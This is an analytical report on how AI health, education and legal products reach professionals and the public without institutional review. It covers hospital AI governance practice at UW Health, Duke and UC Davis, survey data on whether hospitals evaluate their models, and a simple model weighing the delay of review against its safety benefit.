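# What oversight is lost when AI reaches professionals and the public without institutional review

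## How AI products reach doctors, lawyers, teachers and the public without institutional review

Hospitals, law firms and school districts usually decide which software their staff may use. A large hospital may have its security staff, its lawyers and a committee of clinicians review a new product, while in a small law firm one partner may decide alone. An organisation's institutional review layer is the people and procedures that decide whether, and on what terms, its members may use a product. AI developers increasingly offer products that doctors, lawyers, teachers and patients can start using on their own, often free and within minutes. When they do, the review layer plays no part, and someone else has to catch any fault it would have caught.

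Review includes local validation, which means testing a product on the organisation's own data, users or cases before relying on it. A hospital might run a tool on last year's patients and compare its answers with what their doctors found. Review also includes post-deployment monitoring, which means checking after launch whether the product still works safely and recording its failures. It also covers contracts, such as the business associate agreement (BAA) that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires before a vendor handles identifiable patient data for a provider. All of this normally falls to the deployer, the person or organisation that puts an AI system to use, rather than to the developer that built it, and a doctor who signs up alone is the deployer.

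AI products reach users by three routes. In a sale to an institution, the institution signs the contract and gives its staff accounts. In a direct-to-professional release, the developer offers the product to individual licensed or verified professionals, who can start using it without their employer's approval. In a direct-to-consumer release, members of the public get the product for their own use, without going through a professional or institution.

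### OpenAI's three health products

OpenAI took all three routes into health care in the first half of 2026.

| | ChatGPT for Healthcare | ChatGPT for Clinicians | ChatGPT Health (now Health in ChatGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Sale to an institution | Direct-to-professional | Direct-to-consumer |
| Who decides to start | The organisation | The clinician | Any US adult with an account |
| Privacy contract under HIPAA | One BAA for the organisation | Optional BAA, signed by the clinician | None |
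| Patient records | Can connect to the hospital's record system | No connection to record systems | Users connect their own records |

OpenAI (2026), in *Introducing OpenAI for Healthcare*, named eight early customers for the institutional version, including Boston Children's Hospital and HCA Healthcare. Administrators control which staff have access and what each role can do, and audit logs record use. Reviewers can use these controls and logs, but a hospital can buy the product without ever checking the logs. OpenAI also said that clinicians bring their own tools to work because their organisations adopt AI too slowly.

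A few months later OpenAI gave those clinicians their own tool, ChatGPT for Clinicians, which is free for physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, describes a sign-up process in which no step involves the employer. Clinicians sign in to ChatGPT or create an account. An outside verification company then checks their licence and their National Provider Identifier (NPI), the number that the US government issues to health care providers. Clinicians confirm that they are licensed, accept the services agreement and click a button that creates a separate workspace.

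Anyone can look up a doctor's NPI in a public federal registry, so the number alone proves little and verification depends mostly on the licence check. A hospital also makes sure that the people using its clinical software are clinicians, so the licence check is a modest example of a substitute check, meaning a check by someone outside the institution that could catch the same fault. It establishes who the user is, but nothing in the sign-up tests whether the product suits that user's patients.

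An eligible clinician can read and sign a BAA afterwards in the account settings. OpenAI tells clinicians to keep identifiable patient data out of the product unless a BAA is in place and they have the authority to sign it. A doctor employed by a hospital may well lack that authority, and whether an individual's BAA can replace a hospital's is a separate question. The help page also warns that connected apps from other companies may have their own privacy terms, which clinicians should read before using the apps for clinical work. In a hospital with a working review process, a security or legal team would read those terms.

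TechTarget's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* (2026) reported that clinicians can sign up for the product even if their employer already has ChatGPT for Healthcare. Two doctors on the same ward could therefore ask closely related products the same question, with only one of the exchanges recorded in the hospital's audit logs.

The consumer product, ChatGPT Health, began with a waitlist on January 7. People were already giving ordinary ChatGPT their blood tests and medical scans, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) described a separate space where users could connect medical records and wellness apps. It was meant to help them understand test results or prepare for appointments, not to provide diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI said health information from that space would never flow into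 a user's other chats.

On July 23 OpenAI began opening the product to all US adults, including those on the free plan, and changed that design. More than 70% of early users' health conversations had taken place outside the dedicated space, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT can now draw on connected records in any conversation, asking permission each time unless the user turns the prompts off. The change may well make the product more useful. But consumers have only the permission prompt, whereas a hospital that had accepted a product because it kept health conversations separate could have asked its privacy staff to review that decision in July.

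### How OpenEvidence spread before hospitals reviewed it

OpenEvidence, which Daniel Nadler and Zachary Ziegler founded in 2021, began offering its product directly to professionals before OpenAI did and has taken that approach further. The product answers clinical questions with short summaries that link to medical journals. The founders decided not to sell through hospital IT departments, whose purchasing is slow, according to *OpenEvidence* (Shen, 2025), a profile published by the investment firm Contrary. "We treated physicians like consumers," Nadler said in a New York Times article that the Miami Herald ran as *Have a thorny medical question?* (2026).

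The business model made this possible. Doctors use the product for free because advertisers, many of them drug companies, pay for it. According to the company, ads appear on 5% of questions, in the few seconds before an answer arrives, and the advertising system is not connected to the one that writes the answers. The product also worked without patient records. Shen notes that OpenEvidence began to accept identifiable patient data under a BAA only in April 2025, and the New York Times article reported a year later that the company still told physicians not to enter any. OpenEvidence therefore needed neither money nor patient data from hospitals, the two things most likely to bring their purchasing and privacy staff into a decision.

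Accounts differ on who can use OpenEvidence. Shen describes it as a service for US health professionals who supply a National Provider Identifier (NPI). A review, also titled *OpenEvidence*, found that anyone with a web browser could use it and that only the phone app required registration.

OpenEvidence's monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026). The study, published in the medical journal JAMA in October, covered 950,000 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners and 270 million queries. Academics led the study, but its figures are in effect the company's, since they count activity on its own platform. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and JAMA's publisher licenses content to the company, as the French-language site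 iamedicale.org pointed out in *OpenEvidence* (2026).

Outside evidence supports this. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 physicians by Offcall, a career information service for doctors, 45% said they used OpenEvidence. *Public Interest in an AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Tool*, which tracked web searches up to June 2025, found that OpenEvidence drew 98.7% of searches for the leading AI-enabled clinical reference tools, though the comparison included only two other tools.

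About a third of the doctors' questions concerned treatment and 13.9% concerned diagnosis, whereas most published tests of such tools, according to iamedicale.org, deal with diagnosis and exam questions. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the doctor's own field. Doctors are less able to notice a wrong answer about an unfamiliar field, so that is where they benefit most from someone else having tested the tool. The study did not measure whether the answers were right or what happened to patients.

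Shadow IT is technology that people use for work without approval from the organisation responsible for that work. When the technology is an AI tool, it is called shadow AI. OpenEvidence relied on shadow AI, according to the New York Times article. Executives at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, learned from OpenEvidence's leaders in a 2025 meeting that a third of the system's 9,000 doctors were already regular users.

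Hospitals have since begun to integrate the product into their own systems. Mount Sinai announced in March 2026 that it would link to OpenEvidence from patients' electronic records, but it withheld the patient data itself until it had done rigorous testing. *UTMB brings evidence-based AI to clinicians* (UTMB, 2026) describes how the University of Texas Medical Branch put the tool inside its record system the same month, with clinicians logging in through their hospital credentials. *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reports that on December 3 the company offered such integration to every US health system at no charge. The offer includes a BAA for the whole institution and builds on partnerships with more than 500 health systems and provider groups, according to *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*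 (Pennic, 2026). The product once worked without patient data, but the company says that at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, over 60% of queries drew on the patient's record six months after launch.

A hospital in this position reviews a product that its doctors already depend on. It can still set terms, as Mount Sinai did over patient data. Refusing the product is harder, because staff could go back to the free app. A free product may also never reach the spending threshold that triggers a review under an organisation's purchasing rules.

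### Teachers and lawyers

OpenAI also makes the closest equivalent for teachers, ChatGPT for Teachers, which it launched in November 2025. It is free until June 2027 for US school teachers who verify their employment. It includes controls for school and district leaders, so a district can adopt it, but a teacher can also sign up individually at home.

Lawyers have fewer products like the one for clinicians. Specialist companies such as Harvey sell mainly to law firms and corporate legal departments. A lawyer without such an employer can open an ordinary ChatGPT or Claude account with an email address, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asks for proof of admission to the bar. OpenAI does not train its models on what clinicians enter in their version, but whether it trains on what a lawyer enters in an ordinary personal account depends on a setting the lawyer has to find and choose.

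### Unapproved, unreviewed and unregulated

"Unapproved", "unreviewed" and "unregulated" are often used interchangeably, but they describe different problems. A product is unapproved when the organisation responsible for the work has not permitted it. It is unreviewed when nobody in that organisation has examined it, however much the developer has tested it. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, its physician advisers tested 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians*. That testing did not show any hospital how the product would perform with its own patients. A product is unregulated when no law or professional rule governs it or its use, which is rare. Even consumer health apps, most of which fall outside HIPAA, must obey consumer protection law.

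If a hospital doctor uses ChatGPT for Clinicians through a personal account without the hospital's agreement, the use is unapproved, which makes it shadow AI, and the hospital has not reviewed it either. The use is still regulated, because HIPAA still binds the hospital and the doctor, the state medical board can discipline the doctor, and an injured patient can sue. Approval by itself might change little, because the account would be approved under a hospital policy that permits "reference tools" in general, even if nobody had looked at the product.

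For a lawyer who practises alone, "unapproved" means little, because there is no IT department or other institutional reviewer to approve a tool. The tool goes unreviewed unless the lawyer tests it, and the professional duties of competence and confidentiality still apply in full. Direct access has removed no institutional check in this case because none existed, so any estimate of what is lost through such access has to count these lawyers separately from hospital doctors.

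A teacher may use a free account for an AI tool on which the district has never taken a position, even though the district is responsible for pupils' records. Drafting a quiz on photosynthesis exposes nobody's data. But if the teacher pastes in a pupil's essay with the name included and asks for a grade, the federal student privacy law, FERPA, becomes relevant, and the tool may not grade fairly. A district could reasonably allow the quiz and forbid the grading, so a list of approved products would also need to specify the approved uses.

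An approved product can also gain unreviewed features without anybody breaking a rule. A hospital that approved ChatGPT for Healthcare in January 2026 approved a workspace for searching medical evidence and drafting documents. In September, OpenAI announced tools that let health care organisations connect ChatGPT to patient records (Broderick, 2026, *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records*). In November, OpenAI introduced computer-use agents, which operate other software by clicking and typing as a person would (*More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*). A clinician can catch a mistake in a draft before the draft is used, but an agent may already have acted on its mistake. The hospital's January approval still stands, although its reviewers examined a product with neither capability. Connecting patient records at least requires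 a decision by the hospital, so its committee has a chance to review the product again, provided someone there treats a new feature from an approved vendor as a new product.

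## What an institutional check does and how to measure its loss

A hospital that reviews a product uses staff time and delays any benefit the product would bring. The review makes patients safer only if the reviewers find a problem and the hospital acts on it. Review covers at least ten separate tasks. A doctor who signs up for a product alone can do some of them, but others need an organisation.

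### The ten functions of review

Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) divide the work differently but give examples of all ten in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy. They drew on a workshop and on conversations with leaders from health systems, AI companies and regulators, so their examples show what committed organisations do or recommend, which may be far from what a typical hospital does. They found no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe when clinicians use AI.

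| Function | Example from Joyce and colleagues | Fault it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting products | Prefer vendors that disclose known risks and limitations | A product unsuited to the job |
| Local validation | Test the tool on the system's own patients and in the planned workflow, where possible | Errors peculiar to local patients or records |
| Data terms | At Bryan Health, the security and legal groups each have a 12-question assessment for new tools | Weak security or unlawful use of patient data |
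| Access limits | Require credentials for high-risk tools and remove access after serious misuse | Use by people without the right skills |
| Training | Duke Health teaches users the known risks before they start | Too much trust in confident answers |
| Inventory and logs | Keep a searchable list of all clinical AI tools and track their use | Tools that nobody in charge knows about |
| Post-deployment monitoring | Set limits for errors before launch and check against them afterwards | Performance that declines over time |
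| Incident reporting | Duke Health added an AI flag to its ordinary safety reports | Repeated errors that look unrelated |
| Power to stop use | Plan how to switch the tool off and how staff will work without it | A known fault that goes on causing harm |
| A named person who answers for the tool | Duke Health gives each tool a clinical owner and a model owner | A warning that everyone leaves to someone else |

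Duke Health combines several of these functions. When a safety report is flagged as AI-related, a clinical reviewer, a monitor from the AI governance team and the tool's two owners join the hospital's usual investigation. The reviewer records the cause, the severity and the potential for harm, including harm that staff averted. The owners then carry out the fix. Serious cases go to senior leaders, and dashboards show whether problems recur with the same tool.

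Each function depends on others. Without an inventory, investigators may never learn that an AI tool was involved. Without limits agreed before launch, the people monitoring a tool have figures but no threshold at which they must intervene. A doctor working alone can read a tool's data terms and stop using it if it performs badly, but has no way of knowing whether colleagues got the same wrong answer.

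General-purpose products such as ChatGPT are harder to validate, because users decide each time what the tool is for. Joyce and colleagues propose that the hospital define a range of uses and test the product across it. They also want vendors to announce updates, since a changed tool may need another review.

The organisation performs most of these functions, and they would be much the same whichever product it bought. Zhang, Mattie and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing the “elephant in the room” of AI clinical decision support*, concluded that regulators should assess the organisation as well as individual tools. Their main example was software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classed one such product as a moderate-to-high-risk device. A similar model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic records, ran in hundreds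 of hospitals without FDA clearance. An independent evaluation in 2021 found that Epic's model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and that 12% of its alerts were correct.

Zhang and colleagues doubted that any regulator could examine every algorithm of this kind. They proposed that it check whether a hospital and its suppliers can deploy AI safely, using five criteria: digital infrastructure, the working relationship with suppliers, quality management, staff training and openness to outside audit. They acknowledged that this could shut out smaller providers that serve disadvantaged patients. Another difficulty is that a hospital could meet all five criteria and still have no say over an app that its doctors download. Institutions also can't be assumed to provide a check, since Epic's model reached patients through hospitals and their involvement did not ensure that anyone had tested it properly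 first.

### Five premises

The claim that bypassing review costs safety rests on five premises:

1. Review took place.
2. It found faults that mattered.
3. Someone acted on what it found.
4. Nobody else would have caught the faults.
5. The harm avoided exceeds the benefit lost to delay.

If any of them is false for a product, bypassing review of that product does not reduce overall safety. Each is open to a serious objection.

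**Did review take place?** Even hospitals with a committee miss some of the AI they use. *AI Governance in Health Systems*, an earlier Duke-Margolis paper by Parker, Economou and Silcox, draws on work with six health systems that had set up AI governance. Some tools still escaped review, and staff found it hard to notice when a vendor added AI to software they already had. DHInsights also reports that committees see new clinical tools but not the AI features that vendors switch on in personnel or business software already under contract. Kim, Boag and colleagues (2023), in *Organizational Governance of Emerging Technologies*, interviewed 89 people, most of them from health care organisations, and heard that a clinical leader who knows a vendor may start a purchase without any central evaluation. Hospital surveys can show how common such gaps are. A lawyer who practises alone has no institution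 to carry out a review.

There is little evidence on whether institutional review finds faults that matter. According to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026), a 25-member committee at CommonSpirit, a system of 150 hospitals, has rejected 17 proposed uses of AI. This shows that the committee is willing to say no, but not how many of the 17 would have hurt anyone. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) notes that empirical implementations of clinical AI governance "remain rare" despite all the theoretical writing on the subject.

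Reviewers are also likely to miss things. Kim and colleagues' interviewees said that vendors often lacked the documents reviewers needed or refused to share them, and that the evaluators were typically business administrators who didn't know enough about patient care. Some of the governance teams that Parker and colleagues describe had one to three members and relied more on the developer's performance figures, so their reviews mostly repeated the developer's check. *Ethics review as a component of institutional approval* describes a comparable case in research ethics, in which a Canadian project needed approval from an ethics board at each site and every board eventually approved the protocol without changes. Local validation is less likely to be redundant, because patients and records differ between hospitals. The evaluation of Epic's model shows that testing on real patients can expose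 large faults.

The best figures on whether anyone acted after a harm come from patient harm in general, with or without AI. The inspector general of the US health department identified 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018, and later asked the hospitals what they knew about them. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that staff often did not regard the event as harm. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals responded on 266 of the events. Their systems had missed 49% of these and captured 94, and for the other 16% the answer was unclear. Investigators had enough information to follow up 48 of the captured events, and found that hospitals had looked into 17 and made improvements after 11.

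AI committees may have even less power. Parker and colleagues found that some can only make recommendations, while executives or budget holders make the final decision. They also found that monitoring was often concentrated in the pilot phase or just after launch. If a fault appears a year later, there may therefore be nobody with both the duty to look for it and the authority to act.

Other safeguards may catch faults that an institutional review would have caught. A doctor normally reads an AI tool's answer before acting on it, and a pharmacist may query a wrong dose whether or not the hospital approved the software that suggested it. The hospital's general safety systems also keep running when a doctor uses shadow AI. In the inspector general's sample, hospitals most often captured harm through reviews of medical records or real-time patient monitoring, neither of which depends on an AI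 committee.

Toro-Tobon (2026) argues in the BMJ article *Clinician in the loop* that clinicians are not a dependable failsafe. In the article's example, a specialist judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Overruling the tool means extra documentation, a worried patient and a justification for skipping the biopsy, so accepting a wrong answer can be easier. Joyce and colleagues add that people tend to rely too heavily on automated advice, and that patients seldom know AI was involved and so cannot report it. Clinicians and patients therefore catch some errors, but probably fewer than a list of human checkpoints would suggest. Any estimate of what institutional review adds should count only the errors that get past everyone else.

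**Was the delay worth it?** Patients who would benefit from a tool lose out while a committee considers it. The committee may also learn very little by waiting, if the harm appears only in ordinary use. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) presents an economic model of that possibility. A planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods without knowing whether it is harmful, and wider use makes any harm more likely to show.

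Suppose, with invented numbers, that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period and has a 40% chance of also doing damage of 3 in each period. The planner should expect to lose 0.2 in the first period, since 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2. But full adoption also reveals whether the tool is harmful. If it is, the planner drops it. If it is not (a 60% chance), the planner gains another 1 in the second period. With the second period counted at 90% of the first, the expected total is −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.34, so rapid adoption is worthwhile. If the planner cannot reverse the decision, any damage continues and the expected total falls to −0.38.

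Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious answer, finding that adoption should be gradual when society can learn about the risks over time. As Gans points out, learning in their model does not depend on anyone using the technology. Gans's assumption that learning requires use is often more realistic for AI in medicine, because some errors appear only with real patients and busy staff. But Gans's planner also treats the absence of bad news as reassuring, and in hospitals that fail to record half of all harm, that absence is weak evidence of safety. The case for learning through direct release therefore depends on incident reporting and monitoring, two of the functions that such a release can bypass.

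*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models developers who are more optimistic than society about the risks and do not bear all the harm to others. In this model, the best policy is for a regulator either to allow immediate release or to require a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide between wider release and withdrawal. A hospital that pilots an AI tool on one ward follows the same logic.

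### Calculating the loss

The premises can be turned into a simple calculation. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an AI tool prevents 10 harmful errors a month and causes 5 that other checks miss. Counting only the errors that other checks miss takes care of the fourth premise. The first three determine *q*, the share of that harm which review removes:

*q* = coverage × detection × action

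Coverage is the share of the tool's use that goes through review. Detection is the share of the harm in those uses caused by faults the reviewers find, and action is the share of the detected harm that someone prevents. If coverage is 1, detection 0.8 and action 0.5, *q* is 0.4, so review removes 2 of the 5 errors a month.

Under direct release, the tool prevents a net 5 errors a month from the first day, or 5*T* over *T* months. With a review lasting *m* months, it prevents a net 7 a month, but only after the review ends, or 7(*T* − *m*) over the same *T* months. The two totals are equal when *T* = 3.5*m*, which is 3.5 months for a one-month review and 21 months for a six-month review.

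Both lengths are realistic. Intermountain Health, which runs 33 hospitals, aims to go from an idea to a decision in 30 days, according to the American Hospital Association. Kim and colleagues heard that validation alone could take many months. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* followed a programme in England's National Health Service that expected to agree its contracts by November 2023, but the three hospital networks studied in depth signed theirs between March and September 2024. Contract negotiations, as well as safety checks, can delay a purchase.

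The break-even point moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Assumptions | Break-even after a one-month review | Break-even after a six-month review |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3.5 months | 21 months |
| Weak review (*q* = 0.08) | 13.5 months | 81 months |
| A third of doctors use the tool during the review | 2.7 months | 16 months |
| The tool causes 10 errors a month instead of 5 | 1 month | 6 months |

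The rates for the weak review come from the inspector general's study, in which hospitals had definitely captured about 35% of harm events and made improvements after 23% of the captured events that investigators could follow up. Their product is a *q* of about 0.08. The rates describe incident reporting for all kinds of harm, so they are only a rough guide to what an AI committee achieves. A committee with that *q* would need nearly seven years to make up for a six-month delay.

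The row with a third of doctors matches the share at Mount Sinai who were already using OpenEvidence when executives learned of it. If doctors use a tool while the committee deliberates, patients lose less of the benefit but are exposed to the tool's unreviewed faults.

In the last row, the tool harms as often as it helps, so releasing it directly has no net benefit. Waiting for review therefore loses nothing, and the reviewed version is ahead as soon as it launches. This makes the case for review before launch strongest where a tool's benefit is most doubtful. *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)* describes one way to act on this, in which a data scientist asks a short set of screening questions and only riskier tools go on to a full review. The health system that developed the method found that about half of its tools were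 low-risk.

Updates can prevent a slow review from ever making up for the delay it causes. Suppose the developer replaces the tool after 12 months with a version that has the same benefits but new faults. By then, direct release has prevented a net 60 errors, compared with 42 for release after a six-month review. If the hospital that reviewed the tool accepts the new version unreviewed, it stays 18 errors behind. If it withdraws the tool for another six-month review, it falls further behind each year. Release after a one-month review would have prevented a net 77. With these numbers, reviewing first prevents more errors than direct release only if the review takes less than two-sevenths of the time between major updates, or about three and a half months when updates are annual. ChatGPT for Healthcare had two major updates within about ten months of its launch.

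The example also treats all errors as equal, although one missed sepsis case can do more harm than many minor mistakes. It does not account for outright rejection, which removes a tool's benefits along with its harms. Rejecting the tool in the example would lead to a net 5 more errors every month, but rejecting a tool that causes more errors than it prevents would reduce errors from the start.

Several of the ten functions do not delay a tool's use. A hospital can add an AI flag to its incident reports, monitor a tool's errors and prepare to switch it off while doctors are already using it. For these functions *m* is zero, so any harm they remove is a gain from the first day. They also address changes in a tool's behaviour after launch, which testing before launch cannot catch. *Validation is not enough* followed four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months and found that their behaviour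 changed even though nobody had altered the models.

*New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) discusses recommendations from the Coalition for Health AI and the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. It describes this kind of monitoring and incident reporting as likely to require substantial new investment. A hospital with a three-person governance team may have to choose between reviewing new products and monitoring those it has already approved.

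## What hospital committees checked

The most detailed published accounts of how hospitals review AI come from large academic health systems, which have more staff for the work than most. Two of them, University of Wisconsin Health (UW Health) and Duke Health, have described their procedures in enough detail that readers can follow a tool from the first request onwards.

### A sepsis model at UW Health and Duke

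*Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) describes how UW Health reviews clinical AI tools. If an emergency department wants a vendor's model that warns of sepsis, for example, it fills in the first part of an intake form and takes it to a committee whose members include clinicians, data scientists, IT staff and an ethics expert from the law school. If the committee likes the idea, it sets up a subcommittee for that tool. The subcommittee has to complete the rest of the form before the committee can approve anything.

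The subcommittee does most of the testing. It runs the model on UW Health's past and current patients and checks the results both overall and by demographic group. Clinicians compare the model's warnings with the cases they consider real. The members also count the alarms and ask what a nurse or doctor should do when one goes off, because a model can rank patients well and still produce more alarms than the staff can answer. After launch, the subcommittee keeps meeting to check performance.

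Duke's process, called Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight, has four phases, according to *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*. The model first has to perform well on old records. It then goes through "silent evaluation", in which it runs on current patients but clinicians do not see its output. This can expose problems that are not visible in old records. For example, a blood result may appear beside the admission time in last year's data even though it reached the ward hours later.

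Duke Health's *ABCDS Oversight Fast Track Evaluation of Real World Readiness* (2024) lists the evidence reviewers look for at a later checkpoint. This evidence includes a registration form, a fact sheet users can open, and a short summary of the tool's clinical value, safety, usability, fairness and regulatory standing. The team also documents any changes that could alter how regulators classify the model, including changes to its inputs, interface, alert threshold or the decisions it supports. The review committee may ask for research ethics approval before anyone uses the tool on patients.

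Neither system covers every AI tool. UW Health's committee leaves out models with no clear link to clinical care, such as one predicting whether a patient will pay. It may also leave out software inside an FDA-approved device that the hospital cannot modify. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the committee may not know about AI inside a broader product if the vendor does not market it as an algorithm. By October 2025 Duke had a single intake for all technology decisions, with extra oversight where AI was involved, according to *Duke Health Tightens AI Governance, Scales Pilots* (2025). A single intake helps catch hidden AI, because a department has to submit the product even if nobody there realises what it contains, but it does not help with an app on a doctor's phone, because nobody submits a form for it.

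### What the committees approved and refused

UC Davis Health in California has also published a record of its decisions. Its committee first asks whether a proposal has a defined purpose, a way to measure results and the support of the people it affects. It then examines safety, accuracy, fairness and evidence (Williams, Callcut and colleagues, 2023, *S.M.A.R.T. and S.A.F.E*).

| Health system | Tools covered | Published outcomes |
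|---|---|---|
| UW Health, to August 2022 | 9 applications | 10 deployments, 2 retirements, 1 tool stopped before launch |
| UC Davis Health, March 2021 to 2023 | 20 models | 14 approved, 11 sent for extra analysis, 1 declined, 1 withdrawn |
| Duke Health, January 2021 to mid-2022 | 52 models | 52 under management |

The Duke figure comes from Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment*. It counts the tools in the programme, which indicates the workload but not how many tools Duke rejected or changed. Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight* describes a main committee and three specialised subcommittees that share the work.

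UW Health retired two models for reasons other than errors. One predicted busy days in an emergency department so that managers could call in another doctor. The hospital no longer needed the forecast after patient numbers rose and it added regular staff. The tool that UW Health stopped before launch had performed poorly in testing. At UC Davis, the committee declined one proposal because the people it affected disagreed about it, and withdrew another model over questions about whether its inputs were fair.

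Reviewers at these two systems stopped two of 29 tools because of a fault in the tool itself. That count probably understates what the committees did. UC Davis sent more than half of its models to statisticians for closer review, and some of its approvals depended on a successful pilot. UW Health replaced some models with better versions after monitoring the old ones. Departments that expect hard questions may also never submit weak products. But the people who run these committees wrote the accounts, and they didn't estimate how many patients would have been harmed without the review.

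### How many hospitals test their tools

The best national figures come from a survey that the American Hospital Association runs with federal funding. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analyse two years of responses in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. The association wrote to the chief executive of every US hospital and asked for a reply from whoever knew most about its health IT, usually the chief information officer. In 2024, 51% of non-federal acute care hospitals answered. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers so that the sample resembled hospitals nationally in size, ownership, region and other characteristics. Hospitals with good AI governance may still have been more likely to reply, and weighting cannot correct for that.

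About 71% of hospitals used predictive AI linked to their electronic records in 2024. The survey asked those hospitals what share of their models had been evaluated with data from the hospital or its health system.

| Evaluation | All or most models | Some or few models | At least a few models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 2023 | 63% | 17% | 80% |
| Accuracy, 2024 | 71% | 11% | 82% |
| Bias, 2023 | 44% | 29% | 73% |
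| Bias, 2024 | 57% | 17% | 74% |
| Monitoring after launch, 2024 | 58% | 20% | 79% |

The figures of 82%, 74% and 79% therefore include hospitals that had checked only a few of their models. A hospital that tested two of its ten models counts towards the 82%.

The table also helps explain an apparent contradiction. In January 2025, Paige Nong and colleagues reported in the journal Health Affairs that only 61% of hospitals using predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*. Both analyses use the same survey, but Nong's uses the 2023 answers. MedTech Dive puts the number of hospitals with predictive models in Nong's study at 1,696, the same number that Chang and colleagues give for that year. Nong's percentages probably measure the share of hospitals that had tested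 all or most of their models, since they are very close to the 63% and 44% in the table for 2023. If so, most of the gap between 61% and 82% comes from counting different things. The share of hospitals testing all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. Hardly any more hospitals had started testing, but those that tested were covering more of their models.

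A further 15% of hospitals did not know in 2024 whether anyone had evaluated their models for accuracy. The figure was 21% for bias and 18% for monitoring. These answers came from the person who knew the most about the hospital's IT, so doctors on the ward are unlikely to know either.

Small and isolated hospitals checked their models least. The figures below appear to be the shares of hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their models in 2024. Critical access hospitals are rural hospitals with fewer than 25 beds, at least 35 miles from the next hospital.

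| Hospitals using predictive AI | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Records from another vendor | 52% | 45% | 49% |
| Records from the leading vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |

The gap between independent hospitals and those in systems in testing models for accuracy grew from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2024. The wording of the question may account for some of this, since a hospital in a system could count a test that headquarters ran for all its members. Money and skills probably account for more. Nong and colleagues suggested that hospitals may skip evaluation because of its cost, a lack of technical staff, no financial reward or a belief that nobody requires it, according to the Association of Health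 Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. A records vendor's developers know less about a hospital's patients than the hospital's own developers do, but Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals using models from their records vendor were less likely to test them than hospitals that built their own.

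Published advice on governing AI may not help small hospitals much. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) reviewed frameworks for governing AI in health care and found that most suited large academic systems, which have specialists in data science, statistics and IT integration. A rural hospital with two IT staff cannot copy Duke's four phases.

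At a hospital in a large system, a doctor who bypasses review therefore probably skips a test that someone would have run, but at many independent hospitals the doctor skips very little. Independent hospitals were also much less likely to have predictive AI (37%, against 86% of hospitals in systems), so their doctors may have the most to gain from a tool they can get themselves.

All these figures concern predictive AI, which Chang and colleagues define as software that classifies individual patients or gives them a risk score, so they don't cover chatbots. A later round of the survey covers generative AI, the kind that writes text, but *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports only whether hospitals used it, not whether anyone tested it. In 2025, 77% of hospitals used generative AI, up from 32% a year earlier.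 The 2024 figure appears to cover only tools integrated with electronic records, for which the 2025 share was 61%, so the real growth was smaller but still very fast. Most of it came from software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. About 32% of hospitals had a chatbot for patients. The survey asked what the hospital used, so a doctor's personal chatbot account would not normally appear in it.

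The survey also does not distinguish thorough evaluations from perfunctory ones. It does not record what hospitals found or whether they changed anything. The history of a single widely used model is more informative on both points.

### Two versions of the Epic sepsis model

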